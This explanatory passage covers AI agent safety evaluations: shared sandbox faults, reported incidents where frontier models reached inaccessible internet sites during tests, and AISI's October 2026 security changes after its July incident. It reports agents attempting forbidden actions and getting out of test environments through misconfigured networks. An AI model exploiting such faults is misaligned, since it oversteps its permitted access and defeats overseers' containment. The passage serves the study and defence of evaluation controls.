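A fault shared by many runs concentrates the violations, as a risky task that is run every night does. If 1,000 runs all use one sandbox with a 1.2% chance of being misconfigured, and the agent attempts a violation in 1.2% of runs, there will probably be no completed violations. But if the sandbox is misconfigured, there will be about 12.

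Separate sandboxes can also share a fault. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays a CNBC report, describes how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached internet sites that should have been inaccessible during tests. Irregular had hosted the test environments for all three. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on buying such tests, reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. As evidence of how reliably such environments are configured, the three developers' cases are therefore closer to one observation than three.

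Repeating a test doesn't average out a setup error that affects every run. According to Help Net Security, the error in AISI's simulated company network was in a router. Further runs on that network would therefore have given the models the same head start.

Checking every sandbox is often easier than estimating how many are faulty. Before each run, a script can try to contact a harmless outside address and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. This would catch an open connection like the one behind the incidents in Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs, but not an unknown flaw that only a skilled attacker could find. SC Media recommends that buyers also ask whether an evaluator could tell them, months later, which of their runs used a faulty configuration. To do so, the evaluator would need a record of each run's configuration.

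### AISI's changes of October 2026

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, says AISI has completed the first phase of its security work and can resume most evaluation activity. AISI has tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

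Internet controls can stop an attempt from reaching a real target even if the agent ignores its instructions. They may also make the test less realistic, because AISI provided internet access so that agents would have the tools a real attacker would have.

Real-time monitoring can limit the damage when a control fails. Business Standard reports that AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the tests had been running since 25 July.

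Better test design can reduce the number of attempts, for example by avoiding mistakes like the July prompts that ruled out the intended solution.

If AISI's next series of runs contains no completed violations, the result will apply to the agents and the new controls together, as NetInjectBench's result of zero does. To judge the agents alone, AISI would also have to count the attempts that its controls blocked.
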